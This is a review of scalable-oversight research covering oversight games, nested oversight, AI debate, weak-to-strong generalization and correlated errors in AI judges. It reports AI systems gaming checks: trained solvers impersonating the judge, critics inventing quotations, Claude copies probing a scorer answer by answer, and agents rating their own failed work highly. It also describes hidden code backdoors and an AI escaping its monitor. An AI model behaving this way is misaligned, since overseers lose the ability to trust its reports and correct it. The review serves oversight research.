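The experiments used four games. In Mafia, a party game, one player secretly belongs to the mafia and the others talk and vote to find out who it is. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and the overseer picks the winner. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and the overseer inspects it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

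| Game | Effect of general ability on the overseer | Effect on the other side | Overseer's projected success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Improves | Almost none | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Improves faster | Improves | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Improves slowly | Improves faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improves | Almost none | 9.4% |

Debate scores far higher than the other games mainly because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a player who acts at random in those games almost never wins. The judge in Debate is right 51.7 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance.

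The effect of ability also differs between the games. More able debaters did not mislead judges more often. The researchers had expected this because the debaters work against each other. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker because stronger models produced a working flaw more often, not because their flaws were harder to spot. That gain must level off once models nearly always succeed, so extending the trend in a straight line probably exaggerates the danger from much stronger models.

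In Wargames, the escaping AI's ability made so little difference to its success that the monitor's poor odds must come mostly from the scenario, which was hard for the monitor from the start. The narrator's habits may also have mattered, since the same invented scientist, whom the AI tried to manipulate, appeared in 12 percent of the games.

The 14 models spanned only 274 points of general rating, so nobody observed a 400-point gap. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers won little more than half their games against the weakest overseers, and the 10 percent figure comes from extending the fitted lines well beyond the data. The slopes of those lines are better evidence than the percentages. Where the attacker's line slopes upwards, the attacker becomes more skilled as the gap widens while the overseer stays the same, so oversight success rates fall further for stronger systems, though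 in Debate they can fall only to about 50 percent.

### Crossing a large gap in steps

An overseer could try to divide a large gap into smaller steps. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, because a model that got past its overseer would then supervise the next one.

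Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, and that an overseer playing an equally able opponent has an advantage of *A* points. If the total gap is *G* points and the overseers cross it in *n* equal steps, then

chance that every step succeeds = 1 / (1 + 10^((*G*/*n* − *A*)/400))^*n*

For a gap of 800 points, this gives:

| Steps | Chance of success at each step, with a 400-point advantage | Chance that every step succeeds | The same without any advantage |
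|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% | 0.03% |

If the overseer's job is easier than the attacker's when they are equally able, dividing the gap into four steps works much better than crossing it in one, but eight steps are worse than four because there are more chances to fail. Without that advantage, every extra step makes things worse. Even with it, the best plan in this example fails two times out of three.

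The success rates at a 400-point gap already assume the best number of steps for each game. They also treat the steps as independent, although a mistake in one could change how likely the next is to fail.

Companies would have to repeat the process as they build stronger models. If each round carried a 5 percent chance of losing control permanently, the chance of still having control would fall below half after 14 rounds.

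### Why debate might help a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI. Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question. They take turns to speak and can point out each other's errors. A weaker judge, either a person or an AI, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The winner gets a reward at the loser's expense, and training makes the model more likely to argue in ways that win. If the truth is easier to defend than a lie, the model should learn to give true answers.

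Suppose an AI says that 1,024 expenses add up to $500,000, and the judge has time to check only one receipt. The opponent asks for separate totals for the two halves of the list. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong too, so the opponent picks a wrong half and asks for it to be split again. After ten rounds, only one expense is in dispute, and the judge checks its receipt.

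Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that with ideal debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any question in a class called PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs. PSPACE includes many questions about whether the first player in a board game can force a win, where a proof might have to cover every reply. Debate could therefore help with claims that have no short proof, such as "this program has no bugs".

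Real debaters are not ideal. In the expenses example, the opponent has to know which half contains the error. A dishonest debater could make an argument so long and tangled that the opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the faulty step. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a version of debate to reduce this problem. A debater can also win without being right by learning the judge's biases.

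The theory also depends on what debaters aim for. In an example from *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a debater that only tries to limit its worst possible loss has no reason to argue well, because in the worst case it loses every round whatever it says. The debates can then produce many wrong answers. Mistakes stay rare if debaters instead minimise regret, which is how much worse they do than they would have with the best strategy in hindsight.

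### Debate with weaker judges

In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48 to 76 percent and of human judges from 60 to 88 percent. The debaters could quote from the story, so part of the benefit may have come from judges seeing relevant passages. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Judges did not consistently do better on these tasks with debate than alone.

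Training models to win debates also seems to help the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), such training raised judges' accuracy by four percentage points. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge, a set-up called consultancy, brought no such gain.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works. A strong model proposed a solution to a coding problem or logic puzzle, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They compared this with consultancy, which had no critic. The last column below shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, out of 100, for telling right solutions from wrong ones.

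| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone solves | Judge alone solves | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |

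Debate helped with the smallest gap and the two largest, so the gap in problem-solving ability does not predict whether debate helps. Elasky and colleagues found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings without a significant gain, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. Those judges also checked solutions much less often when there was a critic, and tended to summarise the critic's objections instead.

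*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a threshold of ability that the judge has to exceed for debate to help. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. The threshold can't simply be the ability to solve the task, because Gemini 3 Flash benefited from debate although it solved only an eighth of the puzzles.

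A single critique helped the judges about as much as a longer exchange. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which several rounds of argument narrow a dispute to something the judge can check. The judges may have benefited mainly from a competent second opinion.

Very weak judges may need a format other than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested different judges with the same two advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Having the advisers work through their disagreement together beat debate by 6.3 percent for the weakest judge, but did 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse than debate for stronger judges. Weak judges may find an agreed chain of reasoning easier to check than a debate. The risk is that two dishonest advisers could agree on something false, leaving the judge with no objection to read.

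### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people without expertise in the topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while accuracy with a single adviser was about 50 percent.

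The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but accuracy after the debate might still have been no better than a coin toss. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Combining several people's votes in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

AI judges had mixed results. When the researchers gave them no starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be chance. The comparison with people is not quite fair, because these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, which left less room for a debate to help.

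### Training models through debate

Most of these experiments used debate only to help a judge decide. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it to train the debaters, as the original proposal intended. One model solved competition-style maths problems, and a weaker model judged the solutions. The judge could solve about 66 percent of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

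Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about nine in ten of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's approval kept rising while the solutions became less accurate. When a second copy of the model acted as a critic and was rewarded for getting solutions rejected, the judge remained about as good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the solutions' accuracy stayed near its peak.

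That peak was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers trained the model on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45 percent of the difference between those two baselines. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers without correct answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

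Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The model then learned to fool it sooner. Letting the solver reply to the critic largely offset this, bringing accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved with a single critique. The extra reply had made no difference with the stronger judge, so longer debates may be most useful when the gap is large, although Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from them.

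The critic also learned to cheat. In early trials it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited their length. It invented quotations when facing the weakened judge. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it received more reward for attacking every solution. The researchers think debate training will end with models exploiting the judge unless developers restrict the players. A word limit is one such restriction, but it also prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

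### Learning from a weaker teacher

Another approach gives the overseer no help at all. Researchers train a weak model on correct answers, let it label new examples, and then train a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. If the stronger model ends up better than its teacher, they call this weak-to-strong generalization. They measure it by comparing the result with the same strong model trained on correct answers:

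share of the gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60 percent of the time. The strong model is right 80 percent of the time when it learns from correct answers, and 72 percent when it learns from the weak model's answers. The strong model has then recovered 12 of the 20 percentage points, or 60 percent of the gap.

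A student model can surpass its teacher because it has already learned a great deal in earlier training. The teacher's labels mostly show it which task to do, and it may not copy mistakes that follow no clear pattern. But if the teacher's mistakes are consistent, a strong student may learn to reproduce them.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this test in 2023. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered almost 80 percent when the researchers trained it to favor its own confident answers over the weaker model's labels. It recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. That is worrying because developers use such predictions to train AI models to behave well.

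Later refinements have often brought small gains. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a weak model supervised models 14 and 28 times its size. Using the weak model's confidence in its labels raised the strong models' average score from 55.8 to 56.6 percent.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap on a set of chatbot answers. Over the next five days, the copies ran their own experiments, shared their findings and recovered 97 percent, at a cost of about $18,000.

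Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on other tasks, recovering 94 percent of the gap in maths and 47 percent in coding. The second-best method made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, they found no significant improvement. They suspect that this reflects the limits of an early trial, but another possibility is that Claude had found tricks that suited two small models.

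Claude could also submit as many attempts as it liked and see how each scored against the correct answers. People supervising an AI on problems beyond their own ability would have no correct answers to score against. Some copies of Claude abused the scoring by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but even an honest copy could keep whichever methods scored best.

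### Overseers that make the same mistakes

An AI overseer can be very able and still miss errors if it would have made the same ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. A simple version of their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

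Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right 90 percent of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they would agree on 82 percent. If they actually agree on 91 percent, halfway between 82 and 100, their similarity is 0.5 and both are wrong on 5.5 percent. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers they choose and how confident they are.

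Researchers had nine models judge the answers of many others. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

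Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. An invented example shows how this could cancel out much of the benefit of better models. It assumes that the overseer is as accurate as the system it checks and misses exactly those errors it would have made itself:

| Error rate of each model | Similarity | Share of errors the overseer misses | Errors that remain |
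|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 36% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 0.8 | 81% | 4.1% |

From the first row to the last, the number of errors the models make falls by three quarters, but the number that get past the overseer falls by less than half. In practice, an overseer will catch some errors it would have made itself, because checking work is often easier than doing it.

Using an overseer from a different company should at least make it harder for copies of one model to collude. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes legal rules for AI agents, suggests the law could require the system that learns from a responsible person's decisions to run on a different model from the agent. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers share errors about as much as judges from the same provider, so if eight out of ten judges prefer an answer,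 their agreement may be much weaker evidence than it looks.

Even a different type of judge may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically to make decisions tended to make the same errors, and that more advanced versions did not solve the problem. Some of these shared errors may not be real errors, because the researchers measured them against human ratings, and human raters sometimes disagree.

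Independence still helps in some cases. In *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026), AI agents that reviewed their own work mostly gave it high marks even when it had failed, while a reviewer based on weak-to-strong training was better at spotting failures. Carro and colleagues found something similar when AI judges discussed a case. In panels of identical judges, a minority that was right gave in more often than one that was wrong, but the reverse was true in mixed panels.

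Differences between models are also useful in training. Across 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that strong students gained more from a weak teacher on tasks where the two differed more. If models' mistakes keep converging, strong students will gain less from weak teachers.

### Small gaps and known answers

The gaps in these experiments are small compared with those that worry people most. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve two thirds of the problems itself, and several of Elasky and colleagues' judges were only slightly weaker than the models they judged. An overseer far less capable than the system it oversees might fail in ways that experiments with small gaps would not reveal. Kenton and colleagues reply that companies may use each generation of models to supervise the next, in which case small gaps are realistic. But this arrangement is a form of nested oversight,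 so the failures at each step add up.

Researchers also need to know the right answers to count an overseer's mistakes, which is why so many experiments use maths, code and quiz questions. One way round this, which Bowman and colleagues used in 2022, is to have non-experts supervise a model on questions that experts can answer, then ask the experts how well the non-experts did. This works only while some people are better at the task than the overseers, so it can't show how oversight would fare once a system has surpassed everyone. On questions of judgement or values, there may be no agreed answer for a debate to reach, and a persuasive argument may be harder to tell from a sound one.

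Most of the misbehaviour in these experiments was also either instructed or a by-product of training. Engels and colleagues told their models to deceive. Kenton and colleagues told a model to give wrong answers, but it soon ignored the instruction because correct answers earned more reward. A model with a lasting aim of its own might be harder to correct. Debate is especially vulnerable because its two debaters are usually copies of one model, and they could cooperate against the judge if they shared such an aim. Engels and colleagues left this possibility out of their study.

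Companies could learn more by using these methods on their most capable models, where the gaps and stakes are real. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production.
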